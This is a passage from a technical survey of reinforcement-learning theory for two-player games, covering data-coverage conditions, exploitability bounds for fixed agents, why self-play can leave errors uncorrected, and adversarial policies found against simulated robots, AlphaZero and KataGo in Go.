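In simultaneous games, too, the number of joint actions AB turns out to be unnecessary. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replaced it with A + B. Their algorithm uses the whole dataset to build one model of the game and then runs two pessimistic calculations on it, with the sharper kind of penalty used for single agents. Cui and Du's refined algorithm has to split the data into separate parts. For games with a discount factor γ, the number of recorded steps that guarantees an error of ε is about

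C*_clipped × S(A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

If each player has 10 actions, A + B is 20 and AB is 100. If each has 361, the number of points on a Go board, A + B is 722 and AB is 130,321. The bound holds for any level of accuracy, without a minimum amount of data. Yan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

The clipped coefficient is the counterpart of the single-agent one, with occupancy capped at 1/(S(A + B)) instead of 1/S. Without clipping, unilateral concentrability is at least max(A, B), because a deviating player can choose any one of its actions every time, while the data must be divided among all of them.

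These results rely on counts of visits to individual states. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), written at the same time as Cui and Du's work, covers games where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features φ for each state and pair of actions. Its algorithm also computes a lower and an upper value, but the penalty is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Λ adds up the features of all the recorded steps. The penalty is small if the data contain similar combinations of features, even if the state itself never occurs.

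For example, if the data contain 99 steps with only the first feature and 99 with only the second, the square root is 0.1 for either kind of step. It is about 0.07 for an unseen state with half of each feature, so the estimated uncertainty is lower for the unseen state than for the states in the data.

Zhong and colleagues define "relative uncertainty" by adding up these penalties over the same one-sided deviations that Cui and Du use. They prove that low relative uncertainty is necessary and sufficient for learning an equilibrium in such games. They assume that rewards and next states follow the rules of the game, but they let the players choose actions in any way, including with policies that change as they learn. This suits self-play better than the usual assumption of independent draws. The result is hard to apply to Go because nobody has a list of features in which the game is linear.

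A third line of work concerns whether all deviations matter equally. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) compare each candidate pair of policies with every deviation from it. For each deviation, they take an optimistic estimate of what the player would earn by deviating and subtract a pessimistic estimate of what it earns by staying. Their algorithm picks the pair whose largest difference is smallest. A poorly covered deviation then raises the error only if it might still be a good response. For each player, the error bound allows a trade-off between coverage and the quality of the response, because a well-covered deviation can replace the best response if a term is added for how much worse it is by the optimistic estimate.

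They illustrate this with a game in which each player has three actions.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **a₂** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **a₃** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The row player wants a high payoff, and the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). (The paper states the players' aims the other way round, which would make a different pair the equilibrium.) Suppose (a₁, b₁) makes up half the data, while each of the four one-sided deviations makes up one record in 1,000. The bound based on unilateral concentrability requires about 1/(0.001 × 0.01²), or 10 million, records for an error of 0.01. But a few thousand records are enough to show that all four deviations are bad, since each lowers the deviating player's payoff by 0.25. After that, only the payoff of the equilibrium pair needs a precise estimate, which takes about 1/(0.5 × 0.01²), or 20,000, records.

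This improvement does not contradict Cui and Du's theorem, because the missing pair in their example could be a very good deviation, and nothing in the data rules that out. For the same reason, the improvement offers little protection against an adversary whose winning line of play rarely occurs in the data. The algorithm is also impractical, because it has to examine every policy in the class.

### A condition that refers to an unknown equilibrium

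Unilateral concentrability depends on the equilibrium the learner is trying to find. Chen and Zhang (2026) call the condition circular in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, because "one must already know the target equilibrium" to judge whether the data are sufficient.

The objection does not affect the theorem, because Cui and Du's algorithm doesn't use the value of C*. After running the algorithm, one can also compute a bound on the duality gap from the data. The lower value is at most what the first player's policy guarantees, and the upper value is at least the most that the second player's policy can concede, so the gap is no larger than the difference between the two values. In the matrix games the values are 0.25 and 0.75, and their difference of 0.5 equals the duality gap of (a₁, b₂).

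This check needs a valid penalty for every state, and visit counts cannot provide one in Go. The objection also still applies for anyone who wants to know beforehand what data to collect or whether an existing dataset is good enough.

Chen and Zhang's solution is to measure coverage from a known reference policy π_ref for each player. They change the game so that players pay for departing from it. A player's objective becomes its expected payoff minus KL(π‖π_ref)/η, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

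KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same and infinite if π uses an action that the reference policy never uses. A smaller η keeps the players closer to the reference policy.

In this game, a player's best response gives each action a probability proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(ηQ(a)), where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential lies between 1 and e^η, and no action can be more than e^η times as likely as under the reference policy. Each player's equilibrium policy is a best response, so the same bound applies to it.

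The data therefore need to cover only the cases in which one player does anything and the others follow their reference policies. The reference policies are known, so a researcher can estimate this coefficient, C_ref. With m players, the total exploitability in the changed game is at most about

m × η × C_ref × e^(ηm) / n,

apart from constants and a factor for the complexity of the payoff estimates. The algorithm needs no explicit pessimism, and its error falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n. The faster rate comes from the curvature that the KL penalty adds to the objective. A small error in the estimated payoffs moves the policy only slightly, and near the optimum the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that movement.

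The guarantee applies only to single-step games, and it weakens quickly as the players become freer to leave the reference policy. For two players, the factor e^(ηm) is about 7 when η is 1 and about 485 million when η is 10, although the actual density ratios may be much smaller than this limit.

A more serious problem for the study of exploits is that the changed game also penalizes the adversary for unusual play. Take the agent that ignores provocations, and suppose the opponent's reference policy provokes once in a million games. In the original game, an opponent that always provokes gains 1. In the changed game with η = 1, always provoking carries a penalty of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so the opponent rarely provokes. Its best response gains only ln(1 + (e − 1)/1,000,000), or about 0.000002. The agent is almost unexploitable by this measure, but it loses every game to a real adversary.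 Chen and Zhang can thus verify coverage in advance, but only for a game in which rare deviations count for very little.

Two related papers from 2026 also use the KL penalty but do not remove the circularity. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) obtain the 1/n rate for one-step zero-sum games. They assume that the data cover all one-sided deviations from the changed game's equilibrium, which is again unknown, and they consider only opponents that use the same actions as the reference policy.

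*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to games with many steps. But its theorem, as printed, has a condition that amounts to η + ln(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²), where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. If a reference policy ever mixes actions, α is at most 1/2, so the left side is more than 0.69, while the right side is never more than 0.25. The condition can therefore hold only if the reference policies never mix, and in that case the learner has to copy them exactly.

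### When both players learn by policy gradient

Policy gradient methods have their own version of the coverage condition, because they learn from games that the players generate during training. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies two players who each see the state, the reward and their own actions, but not the opponent's actions. Each player adjusts its policy as if the other were part of the environment.

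They define a minimax mismatch coefficient. Write ρ₀ for the distribution of starting states. For any policy of one player, take the other player's best response and find the largest ratio d(s)/ρ₀(s) over all states s. If there are several best responses, use the one with the smallest such ratio. The coefficient, C_G, is the largest value this procedure gives over all policies of either player:

C_G = max over players i and policies π of the other player [ min over i's best responses to π ( max over s of d(s)/ρ₀(s) ) ]

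Both this coefficient and unilateral concentrability leave out states that arise only when both players err. Daskalakis and colleagues give an example with five states. In the first, each player chooses between a good and a bad option, and each of the four combinations leads to a different one of the other states. No game starts in the state that follows two bad choices, and a quarter of games start in each of the remaining four states. A best-responding player never makes a bad choice, so C_G is finite. Concentrability over all pairs of policies is infinite, because two players who both choose badly reach the state where no game starts.

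The two coefficients differ in which player they restrict. Unilateral concentrability fixes one player at an equilibrium policy, so it doesn't require data on an agent that ignores provocations. The minimax mismatch coefficient pairs every policy for one player, however bad, with the other player's best response, so it includes the states to which a perfect adversary would lead a flawed agent.

The convergence theorem requires the players to learn at very different speeds. When both use the same step size, their policies can circle around an equilibrium without approaching it, as happens in rock-paper-scissors when each player keeps adapting to the other's latest moves. In Daskalakis and colleagues' method, one player takes steps of order ε^10.5 and the other takes much larger steps of order ε^6, where ε is the acceptable error. Both also sometimes choose a random action. The fast player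 stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect trains against a near-perfect adversary.

The slow player's average exploitability over the course of training is then at most ε, after a number of episodes of order

M^10.75 × S^1.25 × C_G^17.5 / (ε^12.5 × ζ^48.5).

Here M is the number of actions available to the player who has more of them, and ζ is the smallest probability that the game ends at any step. Halving the error multiplies the required number of episodes by about 5,800, and doubling C_G multiplies it by about 185,000. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents and expect that others can lower them. The guarantee covers only the slow player, but a second run with the roles swapped gives the same guarantee for the other player. The guarantee does not apply to a program like AlphaGo Zero, in which a single network plays both sides, so both learn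 at the same speed.

The coefficient also compares occupancy with the starting distribution ρ₀ rather than with the training data. If every game starts from the same position, as in Go, ρ₀ is zero for all other positions. The coefficient is then infinite if a best response leads to any other position, and the theorem gives no guarantee. In the four-state game, C_G is infinite if every game begins in the start state, and at most 4 if games begin equally often in each of the four states. Players may still visit the trap thousands of times during training when no game begins there, so an infinite C_G does not mean that anything is missing from the data. Designers can make the coefficient finite by beginning some training games in other states, but checking whether ordinary self-play has included a particular state requires the data distribution ρ.

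## Which states does self-play miss, and when does that make an agent exploitable?

The coverage conditions for games describe the data a learner needs to find an equilibrium. The owner of a trained agent has a narrower problem, which is that an opponent may try to steer the agent into states that rarely occurred in its training games. How much the opponent can gain depends on how badly the agent misjudges those states and how much more often the opponent can bring them about than self-play did.

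### How much an opponent can take from a fixed agent

As before, μ is the agent's policy and ν the opponent's. Let V(s) be the agent's estimate of its final result from state s, such as the output of a Go program's value network, where +1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. Once the game has ended, V is the actual result. For a state s and an opponent action b, define

δ(s, b) = V(s) − the average of V(s′),

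where s′ is the next state, and the average covers the agent's own choice of action and any chance events in the rules. If V(s) is 0.3 and the average afterwards is 0.1, δ is 0.2. A positive δ means that the agent is worse off after b than its estimate for s indicated.

The opponent has no move to choose on the agent's own turns. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) describes Go as a simultaneous-move game by giving the waiting player a single dummy action. Giving the opponent a dummy action in the same way lets δ cover the agent's turns.

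The bound takes four steps:

1. In any single game, the drops V(s₀) − V(s₁), V(s₁) − V(s₂) and so on add up to V(s₀) minus the final result, because each value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over many games against ν, V(s₀) minus the agent's average result therefore equals the average δ at each step, summed over the steps.
2. Replace every δ with its positive part δ⁺, which is δ when δ is positive and 0 otherwise. This can only raise the sum.
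3. At each step, the average of δ⁺ in games against ν is the sum of d × δ⁺ over all states and opponent actions. Since d never exceeds C × ρ, this is at most C times the average of δ⁺ over the self-play data for that step.
4. These steps work for any opponent, so we can choose the best response, which holds the agent to its worst-case result.

The conclusion is

V(s₀) − worst-case result ≤ C × Σₜ (average of δ⁺ over the self-play data at step t).

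C is the largest density ratio d/ρ over all opponents, steps, states and opponent actions, while the agent's policy stays at μ.

This bound adapts known results to a fixed agent and is not a published theorem. Its first step is a lemma that *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) uses for a single agent. Xie and Jiang trace parts of the argument to a 1993 paper by Williams and Baird and to later work by Munos. The lemma adds up errors along the path of play, so their limit on the loss grows with the length of the task, not with its square as in Chen and Jiang's proof. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a version for tasks with H steps, where the loss is at most 2H√(C × E) and E is the Bellman error measured on the data.

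Theorists have also extended such bounds to games. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) extends an older kind, which uses the largest error in any state and so requires accuracy even in states that nobody visits. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) instead uses concentrability coefficients for two players.

The left side of the bound is only part of the agent's exploitability, which is

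(value of the game − V(s₀)) + (V(s₀) − worst-case result).

The first part is what the agent gives up by not finding better play, and the bound covers only the second part. In Go, when each player takes each colour equally often, the first part is zero if the value network predicts self-play results correctly, because the value of the game and the agent's average result against a copy of itself are both 0.

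### A line that arises once in ten million games

Suppose the agent that goes left and ignores provocations has a value network that still gives the trap a value of +1, as it did when earlier versions answered provocations. Random noise in training makes the copy on the opponent's side provoke once in 10⁷ games, and every other game is a draw.

| Step | V before | V after | δ | Share of self-play games |
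|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent settles | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nearly all |
| Opponent provokes | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 in 10⁷ |
| Agent ignores the provocation | +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 in 10⁷ |

The summed average of δ⁺ is only 2 × 10⁻⁷, but an opponent that always provokes reaches the trap in every game, so C is 10⁷ and the bound is 2. The true loss is 1, since the agent expects a draw and loses.

The bound is twice the true loss because step 2 discards the −1 in the second row. If we keep the signs, the errors against this opponent add up to −1 + 2 = 1, which is the true loss. Xie and Jiang point out that this kind of cancellation is easy to lose. One of their algorithms preserves it by estimating the density ratio for each state and action instead of using only the largest ratio.

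A run of one million self-play games has about a 90% chance of never containing the trap. If it doesn't, the measured average error is exactly zero, and the data contain no sign of a problem. A tester would need to sample about 30 million fresh self-play games to have a 95% chance of seeing the trap at least once.

Longer training helps less than it seems to. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, played about 44 million games of chess against itself. A line that occurs in one of every 10⁷ games would come up about four times in that many games. But if the buffer held only the latest 500,000 games, as in AlphaGo Zero, the training data would contain no example of that line about 95% of the time.

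The size of C depends on the moves the opponent has to make. If every state can be reached in only one way, the agent's own moves are equally likely against any opponent and cancel out of the ratio. The ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that the agent's copy would play all of the opponent's moves leading to the state. If there are seven such moves and the copy plays each one time in ten, the ratio is 10⁷. If a state can be reached in several ways, its ratio is no larger than the largest ratio for any one of those ways.

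### Why a large ratio alone does not make an agent exploitable

The same formula gives an enormous C in any long game. If the copy has two good options at each of 100 turns and plays each half the time, every resulting line has a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Nearly every middle-game position in Go is new to the program, but KataGo plays most of them very well. An opponent gains only if it can reach a state where δ is also positive.

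Training on similar positions can make a network's estimate for an unseen state accurate, but it can also cause an error. If nearly all provocations of a certain kind fail, a network that has learned this pattern will also predict failure for the rare one that succeeds.

States that the agent's own play never reaches, such as the detour, have a density ratio of 0 and do not contribute to C. Unilateral concentration still requires data on the detour.

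The bound is also too loose to give useful numbers for Go. An accurate value network predicts the average result against a copy, so δ is positive whenever the opponent plays a better move than the copy's average move. If this contributes 0.01 at each of 200 moves, the sum is 2, and the right side of the bound is 2 even when C is 1. An agent that expects a draw can lose at most 1.

However, rearranging the inequality shows what an exploit requires. If an agent's summed average error is e and an adversary makes it score L less than it estimated, then C is at least L/e. An agent with an error of 0.001 in self-play that loses every game it expected to draw must meet some situation at least 1,000 times as often as it did in self-play.

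### How self-play can leave an error uncorrected

Self-play finds many of an agent's mistakes, but an error like the one in the trap can keep the agent from playing the games that would correct it, because a single network evaluates the position for both sides.

In a zero-sum game, a value of +1 for the agent is −1 for the opponent. The copy playing the opponent uses the same network, so it treats provoking as a certain loss and chooses the draw. No game reaches the trap, so no recorded result contradicts the +1, and the next version keeps the same value.

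The table compares this error with two other cases.

| Value the network gives the trap | Actual result for the agent | Copy's choice | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Settles | No new data on the trap |
| −1 | +1 | Provokes | Recorded wins raise the value |
| −1 | −1 | Provokes | The agent can learn to answer |

Self-play therefore corrects errors that encourage a player to enter a line, but it can preserve errors that discourage the player from entering it. We can call the second kind self-protecting.

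An outside adversary has its own network and learns from its results against the fixed victim, so the victim's error in estimating the trap doesn't affect the adversary's choices. The adversaries that beat KataGo trained this way.

This is an argument about what the training loop allows, not a measurement. To confirm it for a real program, researchers would have to show that the network misjudged a line while its copies had the chance to enter it, and that the misjudgement was what kept them out. There are also several ways the protection can fail:

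- The tree search may look far enough ahead to see the true result. In the four-state game it would do so at once, so the trap has to stand for a line whose consequences appear only after dozens of moves.
- The copy avoids the line only if it has something better. If it is already losing, every move has a value near −1, and it may well provoke.
- Training on other positions changes the network's weights, which may correct its estimate of the trap by accident.
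- Random exploration sometimes forces the copy into the line anyway.

### Self-play with deliberate exploration

Self-play does not always produce self-protecting errors. Bai and Jin's algorithm, VI-ULCB, keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the agent's result for every state and pair of actions. The agent's side acts on the upper estimate and the opponent's side acts on the lower one, so each is optimistic about its own result.

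In the four-state game, the lower estimate for an untried provocation is −1, the best possible result for the opponent, so the opponent's side provokes. If the agent's side ignores the provocation and loses, its upper estimate for the untried answer is still +1, so it answers the next time and wins.

The opponent keeps provoking until its lower estimate for provoking rises above 0, the result of settling. This estimate is the average recorded result minus a bonus that shrinks as the number of attempts n grows. If the bonus is 3/√n, for example, the estimate rises above 0 after the agent ignores one provocation and then answers twelve. The data then include both of the agent's actions in the trap, and the opponent returns to settling because it has evidence that provoking fails.

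Bai and Jin measure performance by adding up the duality gap of the current pair of policies over all games, which tests each version of the policies against its best response. The sum grows only in proportion to √T, where T is the number of steps played, so the average gap falls towards zero.

They describe this as the first efficiency guarantee for self-play without restrictive assumptions. Some earlier work assumed a simulator that could sample any state. Another paper assumed that each player could reach every state, whatever the other did. That assumption is false in the four-state game, because no opponent can reach the detour against an agent that goes left.

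Later algorithms need fewer games. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) introduced two that learn values without a model of the game. In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) returned to building a model and came closer to the theoretical minimum. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column assumes 1,000 states, 10 actions per player, 10 steps and a duality gap of 0.1.

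| Algorithm | Self-play games needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | H⁴S²AB/ε² | 10¹⁴ |
| Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² | 10¹² |
| Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 2 × 10¹² |
| Optimistic Nash Value Iteration | H³SAB/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H³S(A + B)/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |

None of these formulas contains a concentrability coefficient, because the algorithms collect the data they need. Daskalakis and colleagues likewise note that sophisticated exploration can avoid depending on a mismatch coefficient. They kept the coefficient in their own theorem because they wanted to describe standard methods.

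All the formulas contain the number of states, so they can't be used for Go. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) removes that dependence. Its algorithm extends GOLF, an optimistic single-agent method, by training two players. The main player follows the equilibrium policy of an optimistic value function, and the exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main player's current policy.

The number of games then depends on a measure of the game's complexity rather than the number of states. In games where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the number of games is about H²d²/ε². With d = 100 features, H = 10 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and an error of ε = 0.1, this is about 100 million games.

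The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The family of value functions must contain, at least approximately, the value of each candidate policy against its best response, and an auxiliary family must satisfy a form of Bellman completeness. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient. Neither is VI-ULCB when players move simultaneously, because choosing policies then requires solving a type of equilibrium problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. VI-ULCB does run in reasonable time on turn-based games.

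### How AlphaZero-type programs explore

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes two simpler methods that AlphaZero uses to vary its self-play games.

The first is noise at the root of the search tree, the current board position. Before each search, the program replaces the network's probability p for each legal move with (1 − ε)p + εη, where η comes from a random distribution over the moves. AlphaZero and KataGo both set ε to 0.25.

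The second is choosing moves randomly early in the game. For the first k moves, the program plays each move with a probability that depends on how many of the search's simulations went through it. After that, it always plays the move with the most simulations.

These methods do little for a line that the network wrongly considers lost, as the search formula shows. Each simulation follows the move with the highest score,

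Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n),

where Q is the average value of the simulations through that move so far, P its probability after noise, N the number of simulations so far and n the number through that move. The constant c sets the amount of exploration.

Suppose the copy on the opponent's side is deciding whether to provoke. The network gives provoking a probability of zero, but by chance all the noise falls on it, so P is 0.25. The search runs 1,600 simulations with c = 1.1 but doesn't reach deep enough to find the true result, so Q is −1 for provoking. By the end of the search, provoking has a score of −1 + 11/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the search has visited it, and settling has a score just above 0. The search therefore visits provoking only about 10 times.

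Provoking thus gets about 10 of the 1,600 simulations. During the first k moves, the program samples in proportion to these counts, so it provokes about 0.6% of the time. A plan that needs three such moves comes up about once in four million games, even if the noise favours the right move every time. After the first k moves, the program never provokes, because settling always has more simulations. The noise therefore makes true zeros in ρ rare only near the start of a game. Later, a self-protecting error can make the density ratio infinite.

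Trudeau and Bowling similarly conclude that self-play can miss states deep in the game. Every game begins at the initial position, and many end before the program has explored much of the later play. Adding more randomness makes the program play worse moves and learn values that reflect them, so designers limit random choices to the opening. Trudeau and Bowling instead start some games from stored positions.

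### What self-play visits, and how accurately it learns

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often AlphaZero agents met each state in four board games: Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. They ranked the states from most to least common and found that frequency falls as a power of rank,

frequency ∝ 1/rank^α,

with α usually between 0.8 and 1.0. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, also describes how often words occur in a language.

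The branching of the game explains most of the power-law relationship between a position's frequency and its rank. If players choose at random among seven moves, as at the start of Connect Four, each of the 7 positions after one move occurs in 1/7 of games, each of the 49 after two moves in 1/49, and so on. A position that occurs in 1/49 of games also has a rank of roughly 49, so frequency is about 1/rank. Neumann and Gros found similar power laws in random play, and other researchers have found them in human games of chess and Go.

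The starting position occurs in every game, so if the law holds over the whole range with α = 1, the state ranked ten-millionth occurs in about one game in ten million, like the trap in the worked example. With α = 0.8, it occurs in about one game in 400,000. Coverage thus has no clear boundary between well-known and unknown states. Most of the states that the agents met in training occurred only once.

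The value network was also less accurate on rare states. Connect Four is small enough for a conventional program to solve, so Neumann and Gros could compare the network's output with the result of perfect play. The average error rose steadily as states became rarer. Larger networks were more accurate but showed the same trend.

The rare states were not harder to evaluate. They tend to come later in the game, when fewer moves remain, and the solver took exponentially less time as rank increased. Lack of data is therefore a more likely explanation than difficulty. Neumann and Gros also cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained chess networks on positions from human games. The networks did better on puzzles when they were trained on all positions equally often than when positions appeared at their natural frequencies.

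This is the best available evidence that a state's rarity in self-play leads to larger errors, but it is limited as evidence about exploits. Neumann and Gros left states that occurred only once out of their loss curves, although these matter most for the theory. They also measured errors in states that the agents visited, while an adversary can lead an agent to other states. Finally, we can't tell from a gradually rising average how many individual states the network gets completely wrong.

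The agents could also become less accurate on states they had once learned. In Oware, the largest network's error on early positions fell and then rose during training, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network retains its accuracy on late positions because their results are nearly fixed, whereas the results of early positions change as the agent improves. The early positions were among the most common in the data, so frequent visits do not always prevent forgetting.

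### How quickly self-play can narrow

Exploration can also collapse during training. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) further trained a strong chess network from the Leela Chess Zero project by self-play, without tree search. They trained versions that differed in how the training encouraged variety. Each version trained for 2,000 steps, with one move from each of 1,024 parallel games per step, or about two million moves.

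To measure the remaining variety, the researchers sampled opening sequences of two moves by each side from a network's own play, without repeats, and counted how many it took to cover 95% of the probability. There are 197,281 legal sequences of this length.

| Network | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| Before self-play training | 22,000 |
| Reward for spreading probability over all moves | 4,100 |
| Penalty for dropping moves the original favoured | 1,400 |
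| Penalty for playing moves the original avoided | 700 |
| No encouragement of variety | 1 |

Without encouragement to explore, a single opening sequence accounted for 99.9% of the probability. Miłosz and colleagues call this failure "self-sealing". The training method learns only from moves the network plays, so once a move's probability reaches zero, no later result can restore it.

The collapse barely showed in the results of ordinary games. In 1,000 games against the original network, one collapsed version won 326, drew 351 and lost 323. But on puzzles with a forced mate in five, its typical probability of playing out the whole solution fell from 16% to 1%. The researchers did not train an adversary against this network, so they did not measure whether the collapse made it more exploitable.

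They also tested whether self-play recovers good moves that a network has almost stopped playing. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. For these positions, they compared the probability that the original had given the right move with the share later solved by the two networks trained with penalties that kept them close to the original.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Share corrected |
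|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

The argument about self-protecting errors predicts this, since a player cannot learn the value of a move it hardly ever tries. But the penalties may explain part of the pattern. One directly discourages moves that the original network avoided, and the other doesn't encourage them. The training was also short and used no search. In AlphaZero, search can raise the probability of a move that the network underrates, if it goes deep enough to reach the benefit.

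## What exploits have been found in agents trained by self-play?

Researchers have trained adversaries against fixed agents to test whether an opponent can bring about states that the agent misjudges. The best-known of these adversaries beat simulated robots and Go programs with play that looks terrible by normal standards.

### Robots that fall over untouched

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat robots in a physics simulator. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. It could observe the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network, and it was rewarded only for winning.

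In one game, the victim is a humanoid runner that tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stops the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stops it in 86% without standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. In humanoid sumo, where falling loses the match, the adversary kneels in the centre of the ring. One victim falls over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two others lose only 62% and 45% of games, less often than they lose to the best ordinary opponents.

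The adversary might win by getting in the runner's way or by changing what the runner observes. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Gets the fixed reading | 78% | 1% |

When the runner cannot see its opponent, it does worse against an ordinary blocker but almost never loses to the adversary. The adversary must therefore win by influencing what the runner observes.

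Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity of the runner's network in games against one ordinary opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the network's activity was in other games. The activity was least probable in games against the adversary.

But unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses. An opponent that moved at random produced activity almost as improbable as the adversary did. Yet random opponents, and opponents that never moved, won less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner, though they won as many as 30–50% in a third game, a penalty shootout. Most victims coped with states that were very rare in their training, so the adversary had to search for rare states where the victim also made a bad mistake. In terms of the bound for a fixed agent, a random opponent makes the density ratio large but leaves the error δ small.

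The attack was much less effective in sumo between four-legged robots. The adversary controls 15 of the numbers that the victim observes, compared with 24 for humanoids, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that controlling more numbers makes it easier to confuse the victim. But a four-legged robot is also harder to tip over, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

### A Go program certain of a lost game

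In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) built a general tool for estimating how exploitable an agent is. Their adversary learns the way AlphaZero does, except that its search draws the victim's moves from the victim's own policy. They first tried it on Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to compute the exact best response. The neural network version found 86–97% of the true exploitability.

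Timbers and colleagues then trained AlphaZero agents to play chess and Go, and attacked both. In chess, the adversary beat a victim that had trained for 50,000 steps but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. Its failure is weak evidence that the later versions are safe, because they think it never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from.

The Go adversary succeeded however much the victim searched, although more search made the exploit slower to find. The victim was strong even without search, when its network could beat two established Go programs in every game. The adversary kept placing stones until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed, which ended the game. The adversary won on points because most computer versions of Go count the board as it stands. Human players would first have removed the adversary's dead stones, and the victim would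 have won.

Until the end, the victim's network rated its position at 1.0, on a scale where 1 is a certain win and 0 a loss. It also gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly examined that move until the last moments. In one case, the search lowered its estimate for passing to 0.23. The agent passed anyway, because it plays the move with the most visits, and passing already had the most.

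Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that the victim saw boards like this only at the very start of self-play and later forgot that they led to a loss. The trap in the four-state game disappears from the buffer in the same way. They do not report looking for such boards in the training games, so the guess is unconfirmed. The search also contributed, since it spent too few visits on passing to override the network in time.

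Wang and colleagues describe a later version of this work in which the adversary won 90% of games against an AlphaZero agent without search and 65% against one that used 800 visits (tree-search simulations) per move. They estimate that the agent with search plays at a level between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

KataGo was a much stronger target. Wang and colleagues attacked it with a method they call victim-play:

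1. The adversary starts with a small, randomly initialised network and plays against a fixed version of KataGo. It trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. The adversary's search draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. It needs a copy that it can run, but not the network's weights.
3. The first opponent is an early, weaker KataGo. When the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to the strongest version with more and more search.

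The first adversary this process produced beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary stakes out one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the rules used, an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player, so the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory.

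Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make KataGo play in a more human way, and KataGo had trained on variants of these rules. Both facts count against the suspicion, which some people held, that KataGo was only passing as a human would in a position that both players regard as won. When it passed, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, while the true figure was 1.2%. On the scale from −1 to +1, the adversary's final pass therefore has an error δ of at least 1.99, out of a possible 2.

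This trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result and trained a second adversary, which exploited a different weakness.

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The second adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The ring is usually so large that its loss decides the game.

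In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The adversary began building the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

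| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that a few hundred visits already make KataGo stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

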